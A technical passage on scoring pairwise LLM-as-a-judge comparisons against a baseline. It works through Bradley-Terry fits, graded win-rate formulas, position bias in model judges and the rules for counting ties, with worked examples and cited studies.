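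### Why the Bradley-Terry model changes nothing here

X's score survived its trip through the Bradley-Terry model unchanged, and the same is true of any candidate that meets only the baseline. To prove it, set the baseline's strength to 0 and let s be the candidate's strength. The model's probability that the candidate wins is then p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). After the script has repeated the large results and split the ties, the candidate has W = 3a + b + t/2 wins in N = 3a + b + t + c + 3d comparisons. The logarithm of the probability of that record is

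L(s) = W ln p + (N − W) ln(1 − p).

The other candidates' strengths do not appear in this expression, so fitting all the candidates together gives the same result as fitting each one alone. The derivative of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), so

dL/ds = W(1 − p) − (N − W)p = W − Np.

The first derivative is zero only when p = W/N. The second derivative, −Np(1 − p), is always negative, so the probability is highest at that point. Converting the fitted strength back into a win rate therefore gives the weighted win rate, W/N. Duplicating the table doubles both W and N, so their ratio stays the same. The factor of 400 and the shift to 1,000 only change the units.

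In the post that launched the benchmark, Li and colleagues report that their Bradley-Terry scores, computed with repeated resampling of the comparisons, were more statistically stable than the win rate against the baseline alone. But the proof applies to every resampled set of comparisons as well as the original, so the two are equal in each. Any difference in stability must have come from something else in the calculations, such as the weighting or the way of resampling.

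The same algebra covers the other formulas. Each judgement enters the model with a target y between 0 and 1, the share of a win it represents, and a weight w, the number of times it counts. The fitted win rate is the sum of wy divided by the sum of w. Kargi and Salinas (2026) point out in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* that splitting a tie into two half-weight rows is equivalent to using a target of 0.5.

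| Score | Targets for +2, +1, 0, −1, −2 | Weights for +2, +1, 0, −1, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed win rate | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Linear score | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Weighted win rate | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 3 |

The linear score counts a narrow victory as three quarters of a win. The weighted win rate counts it as a full win and counts a large victory as three wins, although the judge compared the answers only once.

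The Bradley-Terry model can change the ranking when candidates meet different opponents. Suppose A wins 50% of its comparisons with a strong opponent, B wins 60% of its comparisons with a weak one, and the strong opponent beats the weak one 80% of the time. B has the higher raw win rate. But the model gives A the same strength as the strong opponent, so it predicts that A would beat the weak one 80% of the time and ranks A above B.

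This situation arises in *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people compare browser games that coding agents have built. The benchmark reports a raw win share and a Bradley-Terry score, which adjusts for the opponents each agent faced. The Bradley-Terry score is the chance of beating an average of all the other agents, so no single agent has to serve as the baseline.

The equality also stops being exact if the model includes terms shared by all candidates, such as a style correction, or a penalty that pulls strengths towards zero. The penalty matters little in practice. The one Kargi and Salinas use would change X's score of 61.8% by less than 0.01 percentage points.

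### One set of judgements, two scores

X and Y are invented, and their records are unusually different, so published data give a better idea of how often the choice of formula changes a real ranking. Stanford AIMS Lab's averages are linear scores, and Arena-Hard-Auto's own leaderboard, as of November 2024, gives weighted win rates. The comparison below uses the leaderboard without style correction.

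The two sources very probably describe the same judgements. Both use the same 500 prompts, March 2023 GPT-4 baseline and models, though Stanford's page does not state that its data are the released verdicts. The numbers are also compatible. For example, o1-mini's linear score of 79.1% and weighted win rate of 92.0% can both be right if between about 34% and 47% of its grades were large, which is plausible for the model at the top of the table.

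| Model | Linear score | Weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 79.1 | 92.0 |
| Athene-V2 | 71.6 | 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| Yi-Lightning | 69.2 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 68.5 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60.8 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | 43.7 | 37.7 |

Of Stanford's 36 highest-scoring models, 31 also appear on that leaderboard. The two formulas disagree on the order of only 10 of the 465 pairs these models form. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is third by the weighted win rate but fifth by the linear score, and GPT-4 Turbo and Yi-Lightning swap places. In each of the 10 pairs, the weighted win rates differ by at most 1.4 points, less than the margin of about two points on either side that the leaderboard gives for most models. Real models that win more often mostly seem to win by more too,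 so the choice of formula rarely matters unless two models are close.

The choice of score changes the gaps between models much more than their order. The gap between o1-mini and Mistral Large is 35 points on the linear score and 54 points on the weighted win rate. A developer who reads that a new version gained five points needs to know which score was used, because five points is a larger improvement on the linear score.

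Gemini 1.5 Flash is slightly ahead of the baseline by one formula and slightly behind by the other. If both formulas were applied to the same 1,000 judgements, large losses must outnumber large wins by roughly 40 to 55, and small wins must outnumber small losses by roughly 105 to 145. This is a mild, real case of Y's pattern, with frequent narrow wins and some bad failures.

### Are the grades equally spaced?

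The linear score assumes that the step from a tie to a small win is worth as much as the step from a small win to a large one, but the labels establish only the order of the grades. A judge might call one answer "slightly better" because it has a clearer heading and another "much better" because the answer it was compared with was wrong. The second step could then be worth ten times the first.

Cumulative shares show when the spacing between grades matters. For each grade, the table gives the percentage of prompts on which each candidate received that grade or better.

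| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Large win | 30 | 5 |
| Small win or better | 40 | 55 |
| Tie or better | 50 | 65 |
| Small loss or better | 95 | 85 |

The linear score is the average of all four rows, which is 53.75 for X and 52.5 for Y. The collapsed win rate is the average of the middle two rows, which is 45 for X and 60 for Y. If one candidate led in every row, it would come first by both formulas, by the weighted win rate, and by any other average that gives better grades higher values. Here X leads in the top and bottom rows and Y leads in the middle two, so their order depends on how much each row counts. Checking whether one candidate leads in every row takes a minute and doesn't require deciding what a large win is worth.

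Yorke regards equal spacing as a choice and reached the same conclusions when scoring the comparisons with Arena-Hard-Auto's weights. This is reassuring for Yorke's experiment, which changed the judge's instructions and kept the answers fixed, but it is weaker evidence about candidates that win in different ways.

Another option is to estimate the spacing from data. Kargi and Salinas had eight judge models mark pairs of answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and took the average difference between the marks. They then compared two ways of feeding this difference into a Bradley-Terry model. One recorded only a win, a tie or a loss. The other used the difference, s, to set a target between 0 and 1:

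y = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs)).

They estimated β by maximum likelihood. It determines how quickly the target approaches 1 as the lead in marks grows. If β were 0.5, a lead of one mark would give a target of 0.62 and a lead of six marks would give 0.95. The first mark adds 0.12 to the target and the sixth adds only 0.03, so these targets are not equally spaced either.

Each judge assessed about 25,000 comparisons among 55 models that already had ratings from human votes on Chatbot Arena. When the comparisons were scored only as wins, ties and losses, the resulting ratings put the models in nearly the same order as the human ratings did (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98). But they differed from the human ratings by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points, depending on the judge, because strong models came out too high and weak ones too low. The graded targets reduced the average error to as little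 as 17.9 points.

Kargi and Salinas attribute the distortion to the loss of information about the size of the difference in marks. The typical difference was 0.61 between two models from the top quarter and 1.54 between a model from the top quarter and one from the bottom quarter. Recording both as wins exaggerates the difference between the two strong models.

These results support taking the strength of a preference into account, but not necessarily as Arena-Hard-Auto does. The graded targets reduce the credit for a narrow win and bring the ratings closer together. Arena-Hard-Auto counts a narrow win as one full win and a large win as three, which probably moves strong and weak models further apart. That may make models easier to distinguish, but it is a poor way to estimate how often people would prefer one to another. The evidence is indirect because Kargi and Salinas used many opponents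 instead of one baseline, and a finer scale than five grades.

A better argument for giving large grades extra weight is that they are more repeatable. When Yorke reran the same judge on the same answers, the outcome changed between win, tie and loss on 43.4% of prompts with an average grade of 0. The figure was 33.8% for averages half a grade from 0, 17.6% at one grade, 4.3% at one and a half and 5.5% at two. Some of this drop is inevitable, since a grade of +2 has to move further than a grade of +1 to become a tie, but a large win is still much less likely to be an accident of one run. However, a judge can also repeat the same mistake on every run, and some large grades may be mistakes of this kind.

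### Judges as comparators only

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues instead that an evaluator should measure only how often a candidate wins, not its average quality, because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at measuring quality. Sood still uses the size of the gap between two answers' marks. A small sample of trusted verdicts is used to convert each gap into a probability of winning, and these probabilities are averaged over the prompts. The win rate doesn't show whether the wins were narrow or large, but that is a loss only if the judge could measure the difference reliably. The win rate also keeps its meaning if the judge's marks bunch together or drift over time. By this standard, if the judge's verdicts are right, Y is better than X because it beats the baseline more often.

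Sood tested the claim about judges on 480 answers marked by a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, using GPT-5's scores as a stand-in for the truth. The judge gave 61% of the answers exactly 0.85 out of 1, and its marks had a correlation of only 0.39 with GPT-5's. Sood also compared the answers in pairs. Excluding pairs with equal marks, the judge gave the higher mark to the answer GPT-5 preferred in 73.6% of the remaining pairs. Most of these pairs were answers to different prompts, whereas a baseline comparison uses two answers to the same prompt.

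A smaller test used answers to the same prompt. The judge gave the two answers different marks in 26 of 49 pairs, and it picked the right answer in 22 of those 26, or 84.6%. That figure overstates the judge's accuracy, because 18 of the 26 pairs included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful model, and the judge got all of those right. It was right on four of the other eight, no better than guessing. The experiment supports the claim that the marks are a poor scale for measuring quality, but gives little evidence about whether the judge can compare two good answers.

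The results also contain some evidence that the size of the grade difference is informative. The judge gave both answers equal marks in 86% of pairs from near-identical models, but in only 10% of pairs with an unhelpful answer. This suggests that the grades partly reflect how much the answers differ, even if the scale is crude.

Sood's judge also marked each answer without seeing the other. A judge that sees both answers and calls one "much better" is comparing them, so the instability of separate marks is a weaker objection to its grades. Sood accepts that a win rate is not enough when the decision depends on an absolute standard, such as a safety threshold. For example, a hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records might reject Y for its 15 large losses, however many narrow wins it had.

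### Using only the order of the grades

Ordinal methods are a compromise. They use the fact that +2 is better than +1 without assuming how much better. The most common are cumulative-link models, which extend the Bradley-Terry idea from two outcomes to several. Each candidate has one strength, s, and each boundary between neighbouring grades has a threshold. The chance that the candidate receives grade k or better is

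P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(τₖ − s)),

where τₖ is the threshold for that grade. Five grades need four thresholds, which the software estimates from all the candidates' results along with their strengths. If "much better" requires a far greater difference in quality than "slightly better", its threshold will be far higher. With only wins and losses and a threshold of 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons with a baseline. An analyst with several judges can also give each its own thresholds, which allows for one judge being harsher than another.

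The model also assumes that candidates differ only in strength. If X is stronger than Y, X should do better at every threshold, by the same amount on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds). X and Y are far from meeting this assumption. From the cumulative shares, X's log-odds are 2.10 higher than Y's for a large win, 0.61 lower for a small win or better, 0.62 lower for a tie or better, and 1.21 higher for a small loss or better. A model fitted to these two candidates would put X ahead by about 0.1, which is close to a draw. This would hide what matters most to a user, that X has six times as many large wins and Y is much more likely to win at all. Analysts can also let the spread of grades vary between candidates, but then a single number no longer describes each one.

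The probability of superiority is the chance that one thing does better than another, with a tie counted as half. Calculating it requires no fitted model. The collapsed win rate is the probability of superiority of the candidate's answer over the baseline's, which is the quantity Sood proposes to estimate. An evaluator can also calculate the probability of superiority for two candidates by comparing their grades. If we draw one of X's 100 grades and one of Y's at random, X's is higher with probability 43.25% and the two are equal with probability 17.25%. X's probability of superiority is therefore 43.25% plus half of 17.25%, or 51.9%.

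Random draws don't account for both candidates having answered the same prompts. Comparing their grades prompt by prompt is usually better, because a hard prompt may lower or raise both. The five counts are not enough for this comparison. With the totals in the example, either X or Y could have the higher grade on as many as 65 of the 100 prompts, depending on which prompts each one won. Readers can check which did if the evaluator publishes the grade for every prompt.

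## Position and order effects

A grade should depend only on the two answers, but it can also depend on which one the judge reads first. Position bias is the effect of the answers' order on the grade.

### Bias and random inconsistency

Let g be the grade the judge would give if order had no effect, and let b be the advantage of coming first, measured in grades. The two-order protocol then produces

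candidate first: g + b + e₁

candidate second: g − b + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are random errors. Half the sum of the two grades estimates g, and half the difference estimates b. If b is negative, the judge favours whichever answer comes second.

Random errors vary when the evaluator repeats a comparison unchanged, as in Yorke's three runs of GPT-4.1, but position bias can persist through any number of repeats. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a perfect test-retest reliability of 1, meaning identical verdicts on every run. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured test-retest reliability and position bias in 16 judge models. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992, yet answers in one of the two positions won about 69% of its comparisons.

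Swapping the answers in many pairs and counting how often the winner changes can sometimes distinguish position bias from random inconsistency, though a single swap cannot. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) compares two simple models of a judge that must name a winner. If the judge picks its preferred answer with probability p, independently in each order, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. If it ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, they differ with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%. A rate well above 50% is therefore evidence of position bias.

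Awuni and colleagues used judges from four families of open models released in 2024, and swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict on 55.4% of all pairs. Gemma 2 reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, the rate expected from a judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer 88% of the time. Either random errors or a milder bias could explain the lower rates for Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%).

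### How large the bias is

Researchers noticed the problem as soon as they began using models as judges. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reports that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second, and that the Vicuna chatbot's win rate against Alpaca depended heavily on whose answer came first.

Later work covers many more judges and tasks. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare summaries of science news. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) is a multilingual test of judge models, and *mimeo* (2026) is a study of AI agents that draw on experts' published work. The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

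| Study | Judges | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3 8B | 25%, 44%, 76% |
| Awuni and colleagues | Four families of open models | 42% to 79% |
| Norman and colleagues | 16 models, some from 2026 | Median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four models, forced choice | 24% to 53% |
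| *PRIMEAPE* | Average over its judges | 35% |
| *mimeo* | Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 | 7% to 46%, depending on the question |

These rates are not directly comparable, partly because some of the judges could call a tie. *mimeo* points out that the rate expected from chance depends on how often a judge calls ties. A judge that chose at random among a win, a tie and a loss would change its verdict on two thirds of pairs. If it called ties 80% of the time and split the rest equally between wins and losses, it would change its verdict on only 34%, without being any better at judging.

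Another measure is the net bias, the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. In a larger group of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found net biases from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and more expensive models mostly did better, but GPT-5.4 had a net bias of 8.3 points, compared with 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so these models' bias in normal use may differ.

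A judge with a small net bias can still give unstable verdicts, because it may favour the first answer on some prompts and the second on others. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the first answer in both orders on 15.0% of pairs and the second in both orders on 4.2%. The net bias was therefore only about 11 points, but 35% of verdicts changed when the order was swapped. An evaluator needs both the flip rate, which measures how many verdicts are unstable, and the net bias, which measures how far they lean towards one position.

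The direction of the bias also varies between tasks. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was swapped. It chose the second summary in both orders on 794 of those pairs and the first in both orders on only one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a net bias of only 4.1 points for the same model.

The layout of the prompt can reverse position bias. Zarei and colleagues placed the original article either before or after the two summaries. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52.3% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1.0%. With the article last, those figures became 7.2% and 25.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the summary next to the article had the advantage. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a judge's bias with one prompt and subtract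 it from results that use a different prompt.

Human raters seem to have a smaller order bias than model judges. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human raters preferred the second answer 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, though part of that difference may reflect quality, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its pairs in the opposite order, and both its human raters and its model judge gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) also found order bias in people, but less than in models on average. Human evaluations still need to vary the order, since 5 points is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

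### Close pairs are the most sensitive

Position bias changes more verdicts when the two answers are similar in quality. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a model of judges that shows why. It adds an order term to the Bradley-Terry model, much as a football model might add a term for playing at home, an idea that the statisticians Davidson and Beaver applied to paired comparisons in 1977. If s is the candidate's lead over the baseline in the judge's view, then

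log-odds that the candidate wins = s + b when it comes first, and s − b when it comes second.

Here s and b are measured in log-odds, not grades. Suppose b is 1. If the answers are equally good (s = 0), the candidate's chance of winning is 73% in first position and 27% in second. If s is 3, the chances are 98% and 88%. The same bias moves the close comparison by 46 percentage points and the lopsided one by 10. If the judge always gives the more likely verdict, swapping the answers changes the winner only when s is smaller than b in absolute value.

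Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared groups of three models on AlpacaEval's prompts. In each group with at least one clear gap in strength, verdicts were most consistent across the two orders when the strongest model was compared with the weakest. When GPT-4 Turbo compared Qwen1.5 72B with Claude 3 Sonnet, whose AlpacaEval scores are within one point of each other, it preferred the same model in both orders on only 473 of 805 prompts, or 59%.

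The pattern is less clear when researchers use difficulty or similar wording as a proxy for closeness in quality. Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. A likely reason is that correct and incorrect proofs are easy to tell apart for a judge that can check them but look nearly identical to one that cannot.

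Zarei and colleagues found that pairs whose verdicts changed were barely more alike in wording than the others (average similarity 0.876 versus 0.868). This is weak evidence against the pattern, because almost all their summaries were close paraphrases of one another and similar wording does not mean equal quality. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that order effects did not fully explain why model judges agreed less with people on hard cases, so removing position bias would leave other errors in place.

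### What happens to the score

Suppose the true grade on a prompt is +1, and the bias moves the grade by one step towards whichever answer comes first. The judge gives the candidate +2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. The linear score averages 1 and 0.5 to give the correct value, 0.75. The collapsed win rate, with each verdict converted separately, averages a win and a tie to give 0.75 instead of 1. The weighted win rate counts the large win three times, so the candidate gets 3.5 of 4 points, or 0.875 instead of 1. If the evaluator scores the prompt as a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree about the winner, the result is 0.5.

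The next table repeats the calculation for every true grade, with the score that an unbiased judge would produce in brackets.

| True grade | Candidate first | Candidate second | Linear | Collapsed | Weighted | Disagreement as tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | +1 | 0.875 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| +1 | +2 | 0 | 0.75 (0.75) | 0.75 (1) | 0.875 (1) | 0.5 (1) |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) |
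| −1 | 0 | −2 | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.25 (0) | 0.125 (0) | 0.5 (0) |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 0.125 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The linear score is wrong only in the top and bottom rows. The judge cannot record +3, so a true +2 becomes +2 in one order and +1 in the other, which average +1.5. Averaging the two orders removes a constant shift unless the shift pushes a grade past the end of the scale, in which case the average moves towards the middle. A candidate with 40 true large wins and no large losses on 100 prompts would lose five points. A larger shift would affect small wins too. With a shift of two steps, a true +1 becomes +2 and −1, and the linear score falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

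Averaging the grades before collapsing them, as Yorke does, would restore the full win in the second row. Of the ways to calculate a collapsed win rate, this one best handles a moderate, constant bias.

The same compression affects judges that return probabilities. Cai and colleagues show that averaging the probabilities from the two orders does not, in general, recover the preference of an unbiased judge. For example, if s is 1 and b is 2, the candidate's chance of winning is 95% in first position and 27% in second. These average 61%, but an unbiased judge would give 73%. Averaging the log-odds (3 and −1) gives 1, which converts to 73%.

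### Random order or both orders

An evaluator can protect against order effects by judging each pair once, in a random order. Over many prompts, this gives the same expected score as judging both orders and converting each verdict separately, but takes half as many judgements. In the example, the judge records +2 half the time and 0 the other half. Random ordering adds noise because a candidate may happen to come first on more than half of the prompts or on the close ones. Putting each candidate first on exactly half of the prompts removes part of this noise. The software by Lushtaku and colleagues offers both designs, reserving single judgements for very large experiments.

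Using one fixed order is riskier because, if the baseline always comes first, no analysis of those results can separate the judge's bias from the baseline's strength. A constant bias would shift every candidate's log-odds by the same amount, so their ranking would not change, but 50% would no longer mean parity with the baseline. Cai and colleagues tested a nearly fixed order, with only 5% of pairs swapped, on three sets of human preferences. A model that ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human votes, while models with an order term stayed accurate.

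Xu and colleagues report that, for stronger judges, averaging both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer violations of transitivity than random order, depending on how far apart the models were. The experiment took three models at a time and counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences among them were not transitive. Preferences between 47.5% and 52.5% counted as ties, and some combinations of wins and ties also counted as violations. The experiment did not measure how much closer the win rates came to the truth.

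The "stronger judges" were one judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and the improvement was smallest (17%) when all three models were close in strength. Averaging made the results slightly worse for GPT-3.5 Turbo. More than 96% of its prompts included a comparison that depended on order, so averaging turned many of its preferences into near-ties. Part of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement may have come from extra data, since the averages used two judgements in each order. The result supports using both orders when the budget allows it, but it doesn't show that swapping can make a weak judge reliable.

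### Calling disagreement a tie

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict only if it stays the same when the order is swapped, and recording a tie otherwise. With a forced choice, this gives the same result as averaging the two verdicts, because opposite verdicts average to 0.5, the score for a tie. The two rules differ when the judge calls a tie in one order and a win in the other.

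In that case, the stricter rule can erase real differences. Suppose one candidate has a true grade of +1 on 60 of 100 prompts and a stronger candidate has +1 on 80, with −1 on the rest for both. With a bias of one step, the two orders disagree on every prompt, so the stricter rule gives both candidates 50%. Averaging the separate verdicts gives collapsed win rates of 55% and 65%, which are closer together than the true 60% and 80% but in the right order.

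Awuni and colleagues show that the strict rule loses information even when the two verdicts are opposite. Their judges favoured answers from their own model family by 6.7 percentage points across all pairs, and by 21.1 points on pairs whose verdict did not reverse when the answer order was swapped. Awuni and colleagues do not treat the larger figure as a corrected estimate, because the stable pairs are a selected group and some judges contributed many more of them than others. But scoring the reversed pairs as 0.5 would have hidden any family preference on those pairs. The strict rule is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular verdict than for estimating a win rate.

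### Asking the judge to ignore order

Evaluators have told judges to ignore the order of the answers since at least 2023, when a template in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* included that instruction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still recommends it. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it can backfire.

Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, tested judges from several companies, including versions of Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. Across eight models, the judges chose the second answer about 61% of the time. When the answers were labelled (A) and (B), telling the judge to avoid position bias raised the share of second choices by more than five percentage points. In one case that had been more balanced, the first answer's share fell to 26.6%. The same instruction had different effects with other labels, so an evaluator should test it with the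 answers in both orders before relying on it.

Asking the judge to reason before answering has better support. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of Qwen1.5 72B with Claude 3 Sonnet, reasoning first raised the share of prompts on which the judge had the same preference in both orders from 59% to 71%, but it also increased the number of non-transitive cases.

Zarei and colleagues had judges analyse each summary against four criteria before comparing the two, and also let them answer "equal". Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging on the same criteria without either change. Much of the new agreement was on ties. Judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. The experiment included no human verdicts, so it is unknown whether those ties were correct.

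### Labels, lists and sequences

The order of the scale's labels can affect grades, as can the order of the answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats grading against a written scale as a multiple-choice question, in which the judge may favour an option because of its place in the list. It rotated the scores through different places and found a significant bias in six judges on four data sets, with a pattern that varied by model. The order of the criteria also had a significant effect. Padolsey found that the average score for clarity was about 3.5% lower when judges assessed it last.

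The two-order protocol removes only some of these effects. Arena-Hard-Auto's labels run from "A much better" to "B much better". A judge that favours labels near the top of the list will favour answer A, and swapping the answers gives each model that advantage once. But if the judge favours the middle of the list, it will call too many ties in both orders, and swapping will not help. An evaluator can detect this only by reordering the labels.

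The labels on the answers can also affect which one the judge prefers. In Padolsey's tests, replacing "A" and "B" with abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference for the second answer by four to seven points. The usual swap changes an answer's letter and position together, so it cannot separate the two effects. To separate them, an evaluator can also reverse the letters while leaving the answers in place.

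Ranking several answers at once creates further order effects. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), Qwen 72B put the first text last in 66.7% of cases when ranking texts by how funny they were. When the task combined humour with persuasiveness, the figure was between 4% and 11%. The bias on one ranking task therefore doesn't reliably predict the bias on another.

The order in which human raters see comparisons can also affect their grades. Wändi Bruine de Bruin (2005) found that later performers in the Eurovision Song Contest and figure skating tended to receive higher marks. Someone grading 100 pairs of answers may become tired or stricter, or judge an ordinary answer harshly after an excellent one. If the baseline is fixed, the rater may also begin to recognise its style.

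Giving each rater the prompts in a different random order spreads these effects across the prompts, whereas swapping the two answers does not address them. Evaluators should also mix the candidates within each session. If a rater grades all of one candidate's answers in the morning and all of another's in the afternoon, any change in the rater's standards will look like a difference between the candidates. A model judge avoids this problem if it grades each pair in a separate conversation, because it then has no memory of earlier pairs.

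## Ties and how they are counted

The collapsed win rate counts every tie as half a win for the candidate, whatever the reason for the tie. Other benchmarks drop ties, count them as losses or count them as successes. When ties are common, this choice can change which candidate ranks first.

### Where ties come from

Two answers can tie because both are equally good, as when both scripts delete the right images, or because both are equally bad, as when both scripts ignore the subfolders and are useless to the user. Chatbot Arena has a separate "both are bad" button for the second case, but on the five-grade scale both cases are graded 0.

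A judge sometimes reports a tie because it cannot tell that one answer is better. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested models that score AI-generated videos. They did this by damaging a copy of each video in a known way. In one test, they cut the video into six segments and shuffled them. Human raters preferred the original in all 45 pairs they saw, but a scoring model called VisionReward gave both versions the same score in about 42% of 1,000 pairs. The raters called all 64 pairs of identical videos equal, so they were willing to report ties.

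The scoring rule can create ties too. LiFT, another scoring model in the same study, used only ten distinct scores, gave 40% of videos a score of 0.9, and tied on 61% of pairs. GPT-4.1 tied on 17% to 20% of a small sample when it gave each video a single digit from 0 to 9. Ties fell below 1% when the researchers used the probability-weighted average of its digits instead. Evaluators also create ties when they judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a draw. WildBench can turn a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

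Combining several criteria can also affect whether a comparison counts as a tie. The judge in Jia, Yang and colleagues' *Open Rubric System* (2026) grades each criterion from −2 to +2, and software takes a weighted average. Suppose a candidate is slightly better on accuracy (+1) and slightly worse on style (−1). With equal weights, the average is 0. With a weight of 3 for accuracy and 2 for style, it is +0.2, which is a win if any positive average counts as one.

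### How often judges call ties, and whether they agree

Human judges often declare ties. About 31% of the 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes that LMSYS released for a prediction contest in 2024 were ties, including votes for "both are bad". The tie rate for model judges depends heavily on the instructions and the material, and it exceeded 50% for Zarei and colleagues' closely paraphrased summaries.

Judges agree less about ties than about winners. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of votes on the first question of each conversation, and people agreed with one another on 63%. GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. Among votes without ties, agreement rose to 85% and 81%. Some of this rise is expected, because random guessing gives 33% agreement with three options and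 50% with two. But GPT-4 also went further from chance towards perfect agreement, covering about half the distance with ties and 70% without them.

Ties were also the least repeatable verdicts in Yorke's reruns, so a tie is weak evidence that two answers are equal. However, a large number of ties suggests that the judge found the two models hard to tell apart.

### Four rules

Let w, t and l be the shares of wins, ties and losses, which add up to 1. The four rules are

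ties as half: w + t/2

ties dropped: w / (w + l)

ties as losses: w

wins or ties: w + t.

The table applies them to two candidates, P and Q, and to a third, E, that wins exactly as often as it loses. Each was compared with the baseline on 100 prompts.

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties as half | Ties dropped | Ties as losses | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 75% | 30% | 90% |
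| Q | 55 | 10 | 35 | 60% | 61% | 55% | 65% |
| E | 30 | 40 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 70% |

P and Q have equal win rates when ties count as half a win. P leads by 14 points when ties are dropped and by 25 when they count as wins, but Q leads by 25 when they count as losses. The order changes because P rarely loses to the baseline, while Q beats it more often than P does.

Each rule makes an assumption about how the judge would have decided the tied prompts if forced to choose. Counting a tie as half a win assumes that the tied prompts would have split evenly. Dropping ties assumes that they would have split in the same proportions as the other prompts, so 45 of P's 60 ties would have become wins. The last two rules give every tie to one side, so they produce the lowest and highest scores possible under a forced choice. That range is 30% to 90% for P, but only 55% to 65% for Q.

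Dropping ties moves scores away from 50%. It divides the distance from 50% under the half rule by 1 − t, so P's lead of 10 points becomes 10/0.4, or 25 points. A candidate above 50% stays above it, but a candidate with many ties can overtake one with few. A near-copy of the baseline with two wins, 98 ties and no losses would score 100% instead of 51%.

Arena-Hard-Auto's weighted win rate partly has the same effect, because a tie counts a third as much as a large win or loss. If all of P's and Q's wins and losses were large, P would score 120/180, or 66.7%, and Q would score 170/280, or 60.7%.

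The last two rules also change the score at parity. E is as good as the baseline, but it scores 30% if ties count as losses and 70% if the score is the share of wins or ties. In general, a candidate at parity with tie rate t scores (1 − t)/2 under the first of these rules and (1 + t)/2 under the second. Swapping the candidate and the baseline no longer turns 70% into 30%, since E and the baseline each score 70% on wins or ties.

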